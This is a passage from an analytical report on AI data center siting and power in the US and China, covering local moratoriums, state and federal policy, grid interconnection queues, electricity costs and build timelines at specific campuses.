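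The estimate has two weaknesses. Janosov gives each hexagon an area of about 25 square kilometers, but 4,348 hexagons of that size would cover little more than 1% of the contiguous United States. The mistake cancels out only if the same figure was used for both the density and the total area. More importantly, the method assumes that future sites will resemble past ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts that 38 GW will come online in 2027 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). If that is roughly right, developers will pass the bottom of Janosov's range within about a year. They can do so because they increasingly build power plants along with their data centers. The ceiling therefore describes how much they can build using only the existing grid.

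These studies also help explain why the largest AI campuses are appearing in Texas and the Midwest. Virginia still had the most planned projects of any state on August 24, 2026, according to Construction Dive. The Washington area has 610 existing facilities, compared with 241 around Chicago and 192 around Dallas. But in areas designated as energy communities, NYU Tandon School of Engineering lists 108 facilities under development around Chicago, 58 around Dallas and 26 around Washington. These last counts cover only part of each region, so they are weak evidence of a shift.

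Opposition from residents in Virginia has given developers another reason to look elsewhere. Data Center Watch counted about $46 billion in delayed projects nationwide up to March 2025, and five projects in Virginia accounted for nearly all of that amount.

### How much local opposition stops

Opposition has grown quickly since then. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The group counted another 45 blocked or delayed projects, worth $68 billion, from April to June.

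According to the earlier survey, the group's researchers collect cases from local media, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. A project counts as blocked if local authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition. It counts as delayed if opposition, a lawsuit or a longer review has disrupted the schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. The group cautions that power supply, market conditions and other factors also hold projects up, so opposition may not be the only cause.

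These rules can make the losses look larger than they are. If a developer withdraws a project and proposes a similar one nearby, the first still counts as blocked. The company Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Arizona in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area three months later. That project alone made up more than three-quarters of the $18 billion in blocked projects in the 2025 survey. Carbon Direct, which looked only at AI data centers, found 46 projects that were blocked, withdrawn or stalled from January 2024 to mid-May 2026.

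Moratoriums, or temporary bans on new projects, are the most visible form of opposition. A National League of Cities tracker lists at least 76 local governments that have tried or adopted a moratorium or a permanent ban, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*. The league says its list is incomplete, and SemiAnalysis counts more than 300 moratoriums.

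Very few of these measures have stopped a project so far. SemiAnalysis compared each active restriction with the records of thousands of projects, partly using AI agents. It found about 21 GW of planned capacity in areas with moratoriums, but expected delays to only three projects, with a combined 2.3 GW. A moratorium has to cover a project's site and take effect before the project has its approvals. Michigan's 45 moratoriums affect almost no planned capacity. Guilford County, North Carolina, scheduled a hearing on a moratorium although it had no pending applications. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a township adopted a pause before the developer NorthPoint filed its application, which delayed local approval until the following year.

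The estimates of 2.3 GW and $130 billion are compatible because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis looked at moratoriums and left out rezoning refusals, withdrawals and lawsuits, which Data Center Watch includes. SemiAnalysis's total also excludes a pause on state permits in Texas. Refusing a particular project seems to work better than banning future ones, though bans may still deter companies from applying. SemiAnalysis says its forecast of total construction has barely changed in a year, which suggests that opposition has so far affected where companies build more than how much.

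That could change, because the opposition is broad. Of the officials who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts by early 2025, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (Merino, 2026) counted the local measures on the November 2026 ballot. KVNF reports that the side favoring restrictions won 40 of 41 contests. The partisan outlet American Journal News reports in *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) that 72% of Americans opposed data centers in their own communities in a recent ABC News poll.

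### States compete, and some now pause

In March 2026 no state had enacted a data-center moratorium, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Maine's legislature then passed one, but the governor vetoed it. On July 14, New York became the first state to adopt one when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order instead of a broader bill that both houses had passed, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Oregon's governor has also paused data-center permits. A statewide pause is harder for developers to avoid than a town's because they can't just move to the next county.

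Some towns object to these pauses because they depend on the industry. Umatilla, Oregon, has more than 20 data-center projects, about a fifth of the state's total. In October 2026 its council declared a state of emergency over the tax revenue it expected to lose, and authorized the city manager to seek legal remedies, according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026).

Other states are trying to stop local governments from regulating data centers. West Virginia passed a law that overrides local regulation of them, and at least nine states have considered similar bills on data centers or AI over two years, according to Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block Their Efforts*. In Texas, Hood County rejected a moratorium after a state senator sent a letter threatening legal action and saying that the county had no power to adopt one.

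Supporters of data centers usually argue that if their state doesn't take them, another will. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina made this argument in April 2026, warning that the jobs and tax revenue would go to Virginia or Georgia, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. The tax revenue is a more convincing reason than the jobs. Loudoun County, Virginia, expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers, but a $100 billion campus in Kentucky would create only about 600 permanent jobs, according to an estimate in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Tax breaks reduce this revenue, and a few state governments have begun to remove them.

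Electricity bills are another common complaint. Under President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, companies promise to pay for the power their data centers need, so that other customers don't. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism. The partners in the Kentucky project say they are fulfilling the pledge by paying for dedicated power plants, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. But state utility regulators must approve the project's power agreement and can insist on terms that a pledge can't guarantee.

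Congress has considered turning the promise into law. The Ratepayer Protection Act would require state utility commissions to hold hearings and consider cost-sharing rules, but not to adopt any. A stronger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would make data centers pay the full cost of the transmission upgrades they need. It cleared a procedural vote in the Senate on November 9, 2026.

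### What Washington can do

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure. It directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews for qualifying projects and make federal land available, and it provides for loan guarantees and other financial support. Mondaq's *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* notes that nobody had challenged the order in court by March 2026, and that agencies would have to amend their regulations to carry it out. The order covers only federal permits, so a project on private land still needs zoning approval from the city or county.

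Federal land offers a way around that obstacle. Townsite wanted to lease city land in Boulder City, Nevada, for a data center, but in May 2026 the planning commission recommended refusing. The company had also applied to the federal Bureau of Land Management (BLM) to put a data center on nearby federal land where it already had permission for a solar farm. In June the BLM approved the change without a new environmental review, citing the executive order. The city stood to lose an estimated $2.3 million a year in rent and taxes. The company's last publicly disclosed rent payment to the BLM, in 2023, was $1,207.67.

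Three residents and an environmental group appealed the approval, and in September the Interior Department's appeals board put it on hold, finding the two projects "fundamentally dissimilar". KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* reports that the BLM then withdrew its approval to review the matter again. As of December 2026 the project was still under review. According to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*, the agency has at least 17 applications for data centers on public land in six western states, covering more than 24,000 acres including related power lines and roads. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have proposed banning such projects. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who will chair the Senate's energy committee, is preparing her own bill.

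The Department of Energy has gone further with its own land, much of it at former nuclear-weapons facilities. It chose four of the 16 sites it identified in 2025 for private development, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. The federal government also plans to turn a uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, into an AI data center, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data center* (2026). Pounds' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that the department has changed its mind in Tennessee and is reducing its investment there.

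| Site | Developer | Planned size | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Consortium led by SoftBank, with American Electric Power | 10 GW | Announced March 2026; lease unsigned in August |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW, including over 1.2 GW for computing | Developer chosen July 2026; lease unsigned in August; completion expected in 2031 or 2032 |
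| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease talks since July 2026; no final award |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Two parcels, 245 acres in all | Department declining proposals for now, August 2026 |

These sites are good candidates because they have land, water and transmission lines left over from their earlier uses. But the department depends on companies to finance and fill them. At Paducah, Brookfield was still discussing the space with possible users when the department announced the project.

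The federal government has not taken siting decisions away from states and cities. In November 2026 an AT&T executive called for federal permitting rules that would override conflicting state requirements. An adviser at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, was still discussing guidance that each state could adopt or ignore.

### Should the United States copy the hubs?

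A national hub plan is attractive because the federal government could pick places with spare power, settle the environmental questions once, and save developers from repeating the same dispute in town after town. It could also consider costs that fall outside the area approving a project. A county that approves a data center collects the property tax, while customers elsewhere on the grid may share the cost of supplying its power.

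One argument for leaving the choice to companies and local governments is that communities differ so much. Umatilla wants more data centers and Boulder City's residents mostly don't, and a national siting plan would have difficulty accommodating both. Truthout quotes Leslie Zellers, a lawyer who campaigns against state override laws, as saying that a state legislature can't know enough about every community to decide for it. That objection applies even more strongly to the federal government. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) also favors decentralization, though it is far friendlier to the industry, and argues that state override laws are unlikely to save data centers when they are so unpopular.

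Decentralized choice also limits the damage from a bad decision. When residents resist a project, the developer can withdraw it and try another site, as Tract did in Arizona, while a badly chosen national hub could tie up years of grid investment. Even without a national plan, nearly a third of American data centers have clustered in five metropolitan areas. China's experience doesn't make a strong case for designating hubs either, since Ulanqab had attracted Huawei eight years before planners designated the hubs there.

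This defense weakens as more states adopt pauses, because it depends on developers being able to build in another state. It also does little about costs that cross state lines, though Congress could address those by making data centers pay for grid upgrades, without choosing sites.

Preparing sites in advance is a more promising idea to borrow. The mayor of Elk Grove Village, near Chicago, has proposed a technology park of several hundred acres with industrial zoning, power, water and sewer service already in place and no homes nearby. Developers would know from the start which approvals they still needed. But Lance Alvarez of NTT Global Data Centers told Saxena that such parks offer little to campuses that need a gigawatt. Retired coal plants and former federal industrial sites suit those campuses better because they already have heavy transmission lines. Governments could clear the land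 and publish the conditions for building there, then leave companies to decide whether to come.

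## Getting electricity to the site

A large data center can draw its power from the public grid, from a nearby power plant, or from both. Either way, someone has to check that the lines can carry the load, then pay for and build whatever is missing. In China, planners and state grid companies do much of this before a particular customer has signed up. In the United States, the work usually starts when a developer asks a utility for power, and the connection may then take years.

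### Direct supply in China's hubs

China's state-owned grid companies build new lines to fit national and provincial plans. Much of the country's wind, sunshine and coal is in the north and west, far from the coastal cities. Irene and Nick note that in 2022 the west had 70% of China's renewable energy, while the east had 80% of its compute. The grid companies already send western power to the coast over ultra-high-voltage lines, some of them more than 1,000 km long. The hubs make it possible to use the power near its source instead and send only data to the coast.

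Some hubs now connect wind and solar plants directly to data centers, an arrangement planners call "green direct connection". In the Horinger cluster, the power company Huadian supplies a group of data centers through a dedicated line that bypasses the public grid. Global Times reports that the 360 MW first phase is running and can deliver more than 700 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. Two further phases, which it describes as 500 MW projects, were due for completion by the end of 2026.

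The project's output of 700 million kWh a year averages 80 MW, or 22% of its capacity, because the wind drops and the sun sets. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 million kWh a year, so the entire first phase could match about 80% of that site's annual use, but not hour by hour. The data center would need storage or the public grid on still nights, and the project would have surplus power on windy afternoons. At the same ratio of output to capacity, a campus that draws a steady 1 GW would need about 4.5 GW of wind and solar to match its use over a year.

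A larger project is in Zhongwei, Ningxia, where a 500 MW solar farm on the edge of the Tengger Desert began supplying a China Mobile data center directly in May 2026. A 1.5 GW wind farm about 40 km away was due to connect to the grid that September. The company estimates that the two plants can together meet the cluster's annual demand of 2.29 billion kWh, including demand from data centers not yet built, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). That demand averages 261 MW, so the company is installing almost eight megawatts of wind and solar for each megawatt of average use. The wind farm should help supply the cluster at night. Natural cooling works there for eight to ten months a year, which reduces the cluster's electricity demand.

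### Waiting for the grid in the United States

An American developer first asks the utility for a connection of a certain size. Engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the grid and check whether any line or transformer would overload at peak demand or when another part of the system fails. If so, they list the upgrades the grid needs. The developer signs a contract and puts up money, the utility orders equipment and builds, and only then can the data center draw its full load. The consultancy McKinsey puts the average wait for a grid connection at more than four years worldwide, and up to a decade in some markets.

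Virginia has some of the longest waits for a grid connection in the country. In August 2024 the utility Dominion Energy warned that connecting a data center of more than 100 MW could take as long as seven years, one to three years longer than before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024). The usual wait had been three to four years, according to Axios (2024). Projects that Dominion had already evaluated kept their earlier dates.

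Requests have grown since then. Dominion told state regulators in February 2026 that it had about 70,000 MW of data-center requests, nearly three times its record peak load (JoJack, 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). Developers will never build many of these projects, but the utility still has to deal with the requests. About 25,000 MW had a projected connection date before the end of 2031, and the other 45,000 MW had no date. Dominion takes up about ten large requests at a time and caps each project at 300 MW, according to News From The States. A gigawatt campus would therefore need at least four requests.

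Texas has tried to fix the study process. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, used to study large projects one at a time. Each new project could invalidate the results for projects further along, so engineers had to repeat studies and everyone waited longer. Under rules adopted in June 2026, ERCOT studies all eligible sites above 75 MW together and gives each one a share of what the grid can carry.

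Even under the reformed process, a project in the first group, called Batch Zero, could wait more than a year for the final transmission plan. According to ERCOT (2026), developers had to submit their documents by July 10, 2026. They would learn in spring 2027 how much power they could have, then post financial security and prove that they control their sites. ERCOT would publish the final plan in fall 2027, and the utility might still have lines to build after that.

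The schedule slipped within weeks. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered audits of all data centers before the state approved any more connections. ERCOT then announced that it would miss its August 7 deadline for classifying the Batch Zero projects, according to *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Soos, 2026). *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says the state had frozen all new permits by October.

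Texas's one big advantage over Virginia is that it has been building power plants, which matters because a shorter study cannot make up for a shortage of generation. Cleanview's *Which Utilities and Grids Are Seeing the Most Data Center Demand?* (2026) calculates that ERCOT's fleet grew by 58 GW from 2020 through 2025, after retirements. The fleet of PJM Interconnection, the grid operator whose region includes Virginia, grew by only about 7 GW, because owners retired 21 GW of old plants while adding 28 GW of new ones.

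### Who pays, and who loses power first

Large data centers can raise costs for other customers because they may need new lines and substations, and because they add to demand when power is already scarce. Neither federal nor state regulators alone can fully settle who bears these costs, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the rates and terms for interstate transmission, while states decide what retail customers pay.

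On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend their rules for large loads within 60 days or propose new ones. ERCOT was not among them. FERC named five areas for reform:

- faster studies of large loads
- protection for other customers against paying for a data center's upgrades
- rules for data centers that have generation on site or next door
- new services for customers that can reduce their use on request
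- joint studies of power plants and the large loads near them

The orders did not themselves change any tariff, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes. They also left siting and retail rates to the states.

That division of powers had already caused trouble for PJM, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and expects a supply shortfall of about 6.8 GW. PJM had proposed that new large users either bring new generating capacity or accept that it could cut their power first in an emergency. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission found it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. FERC did let PJM keep a registry of large users, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed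 at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, but states decide which customers lose power first.

PJM filed a plan on November 16 to study power plants and data centers together and cut the study time from two years to 12 months, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. A data center could connect sooner if it showed that it could reduce its power use within five minutes of an order. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure to do so and end it after a second.

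The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM expects to take the first applications under the new process in late November 2027, so a 12-month study would not finish until around the end of 2028. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, had warned in October that combining the studies could make delays longer. PJM has a reasonable case for combining them, since a data center and the plant that supplies it often depend on the same lines. But one late power plant could hold up the data centers in the same study.

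The other five operators also filed proposals in November. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the proposals use similar tools but do not form a national system. FERC was still taking comments at the start of December.

| Grid operator | Paying for upgrades | Terms of service |
|---|---|---|
| PJM (Mid-Atlantic and Midwest) | Local transmission owners propose the rules separately | Earlier connection for sites that can cut their use within five minutes |
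| Southwest Power Pool | Region pays up to a cap; data center pays the rest | Interruptible service for up to seven years while the grid catches up |
| ISO New England | Data center pays, with an exit fee if it leaves | Customers that want firm service must bring new power supply |
| New York ISO | Cost allocation and security agreements | Firm, interruptible and zero-withdrawal options |

Under the Southwest Power Pool's cap, the region would pay up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. A project reaches the $25 million limit at 50 MW, so a gigawatt campus would get no more help than a 50 MW site. This might lead developers to look for places where the grid needs few upgrades, which would be a useful result.

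State regulators are also making data centers pay for capacity they reserve. *Prove It* (Nieboer, 2026), a note from the energy research firm Enverus, reports that one Dominion rate bills large users for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity, whether or not they use it. In Ohio, large customers must commit to 12-year contracts before a utility will invest in new substations or lines for them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). Google was the first to accept those terms, but smaller developers will find such a long commitment harder.

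### Power plants on site

Some developers build their own power plants to avoid the wait. Nieboer reports a colleague's estimate that a 1 GW campus with solar, batteries and gas on its own side of the meter can start in 30 months, compared with 72 months for one that relies on the grid. He doesn't explain how these numbers were calculated, so they are best treated as an industry estimate, though they are consistent with the waits in Virginia.

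Gas is attractive because it can supply power at any hour and the United States has an extensive pipeline network. The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive argue that this competitive pipeline system gives data centers a real alternative to the grid, according to Mondaq's summary of their work, *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*. But on-site gas also involves delays, because the developer needs an air permit and a pipeline connection. A campus with no grid connection also needs spare generators, since one broken turbine could otherwise stop thousands of chips. McKinsey reports that lead times for generators, transformers and other key equipment have more than doubled since 2019, in some cases to more than three years.

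Other developers build next to an existing power plant, which is quicker but takes electricity away from other customers. In Freestone County, Texas, the data-center company CyrusOne is putting a 760 MW campus beside a gas plant owned by Constellation. The state's utility commission approved it in May 2026 on the condition that the campus can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT. In Pennsylvania, FERC rejected a bid to send Amazon more power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, after other utilities complained that Amazon would avoid its share of grid costs. The companies restructured the deal, and McEntush says Amazon now pays for delivery like any other customer.

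Texas and PJM treat on-site generation differently. ERCOT's new rules let on-site generation offset the transmission capacity a campus needs, so a data center with its own turbines can connect at a higher load. PJM proposes to let a retail customer subtract no more than 50 MW of on-site generation from its grid use, with some exemptions. Without an exemption, a campus with a 500 MW load and a 500 MW gas plant would still count as a 450 MW customer. PJM's rule would protect other customers if the plant broke down and the campus drew on the grid, but it would also give campuses less reason to build their own plants.

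### What cheaper power is worth

A China Mobile manager in Inner Mongolia said the full price of electricity for computing centers there was about 0.33 yuan (4.8 US cents) per kWh, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan (about 11 cents) around Beijing and in the Yangtze delta. His company sells computing from Inner Mongolia, so he has an interest in the comparison, but McKinsey's figures support the eastern price. McKinsey estimates that a data center in Beijing or Shanghai costs about $200 per megawatt-hour to build and run, excluding chips and servers, and that utilities make up 55% of this, or about 11 cents per kWh.

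American industrial customers paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour on average in 2024, according to the federal Energy Information Administration, well above the price in Inner Mongolia but well below Shanghai's. Prices vary widely between states, and some have risen since. The economist Severin Borenstein told a conference in August 2026 that growing demand had added 2 to 3 cents to retail prices in PJM's region. Adding that much to the national average would bring an American data center's price close to what one in Shanghai pays.

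A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 million kWh a year. Moving it from the east to Inner Mongolia saves about 0.45 yuan per kWh, or 394 million yuan ($57 million) a year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska with 237 MW of IT power cost $9.0 billion, or about $3.8 billion per 100 MW. The annual saving is therefore about 1.5% of the capital cost.

The calculation compares 100 MW of electricity use with 100 MW of IT power. The two are close, since a site with 100 MW of IT power draws between 84 and 112 MW after allowing for cooling and for average use below the peak. The capital cost is less certain because the estimate is for Google's chips at an American site, and Chinese chips may be cheaper or more expensive.

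| Electricity price | Yearly bill at a steady 100 MW | Electricity as a share of capital plus three years of power |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia, 4.8 cents | $42 million | 3% |
| US industrial average, about 8 cents | $70 million | 5% |
| Beijing and Yangtze delta, about 11 cents | $99 million | 7% |

These results help settle the dispute over how much electricity matters. The NDRC's 70% is a share of operating costs, while the 5% that Irene and Nick cite is a share of total cost over three years, so both can be true. If electricity is 70% of operating costs at the eastern price, the site spends $99 million a year on electricity and about $43 million on staff, maintenance and everything else. Once the $3.8 billion for chips and buildings is included, electricity is about 7% of the three-year total.

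Which figure matters depends on whether the company buys the chips. A company that rents out space and power does not. At McKinsey's $200 per megawatt-hour, its costs for this site would be about $175 million a year, and a saving of $57 million would cut them by a third. For an AI company that has to buy the chips, the same saving is a small share of total costs. The NDRC's argument is therefore sound for landlords such as the state telecom operators, but it does little to predict where the companies with the largest AI budgets will go.

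An AI company usually gains more from getting power early than from getting it cheaply. Servers and networking account for about $2.6 billion of the $3.8 billion. If they last five years, they lose about $43 million in value each month, so leaving them idle for six weeks costs more than the company would save in a year from Inner Mongolia's cheap power. A company that has not yet bought its chips avoids that loss but still gives up the revenue. Developers may therefore accept expensive on-site gas. Even if gas power cost twice the American industrial average, the extra $70 million a year would be less than the value the equipment loses in two months. McKinsey likewise finds that a better schedule is often worth more to developers than a lower cost.

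### Less efficient chips need more power

The comparison so far leaves out differences in chip efficiency. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and McKinsey notes that the weaker chips generally used there need more energy for the same computing. This can erase the benefit of cheap power.

Google's Omaha site gives an idea of how much chips can differ in computing per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the site's first building, which opened in 2024, held 40,000 H100-equivalents with 79 MW of IT power. The third, which opened in mid-2026, added 111,000 with the same amount of power. Google would have needed about 220 MW to match the third building's computing with the first building's chips. This comparison is between generations of one company's chips, measured at their maximum speed, and the gap between American and Chinese chips may be larger or smaller.

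Electricity costs 4.8 cents in Inner Mongolia, against an American average of 8, so a data center there can use less efficient chips that need up to about 67% more electricity for the same work before its power bill exceeds that of an average American one. Eastern China has no such advantage, because power there costs more than the American average. In November 2025, China began offering electricity discounts of up to 50% to data centers that use domestic chips, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an Australian policy institute's article in The Strategist. At the full discount, a chip that needs twice the electricity costs no more to run. The article interprets the discounts partly as a sign of weak demand, but the inefficiency of the chips is enough to explain them.

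A discount lowers a site's electricity bill but not the amount of power it needs. A campus whose chips use twice as much electricity needs a connection twice as large, more cooling and more wind turbines. It therefore puts more strain on the grid, which takes longer to expand than the rest of the system.

### How real is China's energy advantage?

Nationally, China has plenty of electricity for its data centers. They used 166 billion kWh in 2024, twice as much as in 2019, according to Chinese figures cited by Xinhua. The Strategist puts their share of national electricity consumption at 1.68%. If their use tripled and all other use stayed the same, their share would still be only about 5%.

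The Strategist says that American data centers use more electricity than China's, both in absolute terms and as a share of national consumption. A Harvard-led study cited by The Vanguard USA estimated that 403 of the largest American data centers used about 82 billion kWh in a year. Data centers also account for most of the growth in American demand. In its 2025 forecast, the grid operator PJM expects its peak load to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW of that.

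National totals are a poor guide to the supply at a particular site, however. Ma finds that China's largest computing clusters are in the regions with the highest rates of curtailment, where wind and solar plants produce power that the grid cannot use or carry. The Strategist says that curtailment in the west still exceeds 30%, but it gives no source, and the figure may reflect the worst places or times rather than the region as a whole. Electricity that would otherwise be discarded is very cheap, but it's an unreliable supply for chips that run day and night, because the surplus depends on wind and sun.

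Coal fills many of the gaps. The Horinger project's figures suggest that the local grid relies heavily on it. Huadian says the first phase will supply 700 million kWh a year and avoid 630,000 tons of carbon dioxide. That is 0.9 kilograms per kWh, about what a coal plant emits, so Huadian is assuming that its wind and solar power replaces electricity that comes almost entirely from coal. Coal is part of China's advantage for an AI company that mostly wants reliable power, but it counts against the program's environmental claims, and a data center that runs on coal power at night does nothing to use up surplus solar power.

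Transmission limits create the advantage and confine it to certain regions. If the grid companies could easily move all of the west's surplus power to the coast, less of it would be curtailed and Inner Mongolia would have less reason to charge under half the eastern price. The low price is therefore available mainly to companies that will build there. A data center that has to be in Shanghai pays more for electricity than the American industrial average and draws on a grid that relies heavily on coal.

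The United States still has more data center capacity than China, despite China's cheap power and the American queues. McKinsey puts the 2025 capacity of large cloud and rented data centers at 36 GW in the United States and 20 GW in China. Chinese companies have less money to spend on AI infrastructure and cannot freely buy the best chips. If those limits eased, the power already available in the hubs would become much more valuable.

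## How fast each country turns plans into working compute

Claims that one country builds data centers faster than the other often compare different things. A project goes through three intervals before its chips do any work: from announcement to ground-breaking, from ground-breaking to first power, and from first power to installed chips. Growth in a country's total compute is a separate measure. It also depends on how many projects are under way and how good their chips are, so a country can put up buildings very quickly and still add little compute.

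Build times are better measured from land clearing, which shows up in satellite images, than from announcements, which can come years before anyone is ready to build. The US Department of Energy chose a developer for Paducah in July 2026, but the expected completion date is 2031 or 2032. In Horinger, crews began clearing land for Huawei in October 2023, straight after an official ceremony. Officials had probably settled the land and power before the ceremony, so the short gap makes the project look faster than it was. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

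### Two American sites

Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to February 28, 2025. By September 8 the site had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, but crews had not fully connected its gas turbines, just across the state line in Mississippi. The turbines looked connected by October 19, and Epoch AI believes the first 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running by then, less than eight months after land clearing began.

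The site had 239 MW of IT power and 278,000 H100-equivalents of compute in October 2025. Its compute doubled by early April 2026 and doubled again by June 15, when the site reached 946 MW and 1.112 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027.

Colossus 2 is not typical of American construction, because its owner started with an existing building and avoided the wait for a grid connection by bringing its own power plant. The owner had done much the same at the first Colossus, where SemiAnalysis says it built a cluster of 100,000 chips in four months. SemiAnalysis also estimates that an AI cloud can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. On that estimate, opening a 400 MW site six months early would bring in at least $2 billion.

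Stargate Abilene shows that a building can go up long before it provides working compute. The first two of its eight buildings went live at the end of September 2025, and Crusoe, the developer, finished the frame of the last one in mid-November. But in February 2026 there was still no news of commercial operation at the other six, according to Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* (2026). Bloomberg had reported that labor and material shortages were delaying some of Oracle and OpenAI's projects, though Oracle denied it and said Abilene was on schedule.

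By November 2026 Epoch AI put Abilene at 824 MW of IT power and 1.019 million H100-equivalents. Both figures are four times those for the first two buildings, so all eight appear to be running, which means the other six came online within about 13 months of the first two. Counting all eight buildings as capacity in November 2025 would have overstated the site's compute about fourfold.

### Two Chinese sites

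Huawei's first AI building at Horinger took 20 months from land clearing to operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) finds it running on June 11, 2025, with 42 MW of IT power and 19,000 H100-equivalents. A second AI building was running by May 12, 2026, and a third by August 18, which brought the site to 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. A fourth passed its completion check around September 23. Epoch AI allows three months for installing the servers, so it expects that building to start operating in December.

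Progress between those dates was uneven. The second building to open was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but took another 15 months to start running. The first building took less than four months from a similar stage. A chip shortage could explain the difference, since Huawei has little reason to rush a building it can't fill. However, the images show only that cooling equipment was missing and that a crane was still there in March 2026.

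Envision's campus in Ulanqab, called Galaxy, went up faster. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) toured it in September for SemiAnalysis's *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*. Envision delivered the first 120 MW in August 2026, within a year and at a fifth of American costs. Labor is one reason for the speed. According to a local report, nearly 30,000 construction workers were on 22 data-center projects in the surrounding industrial zone. Envision also built its own wind farms and a dedicated power line. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* adds that 420 MW of wind turbines should supply over 60% of the electricity for the first two phases, with batteries to cover four hours of weak wind. Envision and SpaceXAI thus both saved time by supplying their own power, Envision with wind farms and SpaceXAI with gas turbines.

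Sources give different figures for Galaxy's planned capacity. Tan and colleagues give 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027, and 3 GW for all of Envision's planned data centers in Inner Mongolia. Global Times reported 2 GW for the campus, which may cover a different set of buildings or include cooling. If 800 MW is right, the planned total for the three Ulanqab campuses described earlier falls from 3.7 GW to 2.5 GW.

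Galaxy's 120 MW also measures buildings and power, not chips. Envision is building the campus for two internet companies it has not named, and the number of chips they have installed is unknown. The first phase would hold about 57,000 H100-equivalents if it were filled with Huawei chips at Horinger's ratio of compute to power, or about 141,000 with the Nvidia chips used at Colossus 2.

| Site | First capacity | IT power, autumn 2026 | H100-equivalents | Planned IT power |
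|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | October 2025 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,531 MW in early 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | September 2025 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | About 820 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | June 2025 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 351 MW in early 2028 |
| Envision Galaxy | August 2026 | 120 MW delivered | Unknown | 800 MW by the end of 2027 |

The biggest difference is how fast sites grow after they open. After their first chips started running, Colossus 2 added about 89 MW a month, Abilene about 46 MW and Horinger 9 MW. To finish Galaxy on time, Envision would have to add more than 40 MW a month, about four times the pace of the first phase. That pace is possible with so many workers already there, but so far it is only planned.

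Reported build times depend heavily on which milestone counts as completion, as Huawei's sister campus at Wuhu shows. ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров* reports that construction there took about nine months, against the usual 18 to 24. Epoch AI estimates that a building at the same campus needs 550 days, or 18 months, to become fully operational. Both figures can be right if the first covers only construction and the second includes getting the servers installed and working.

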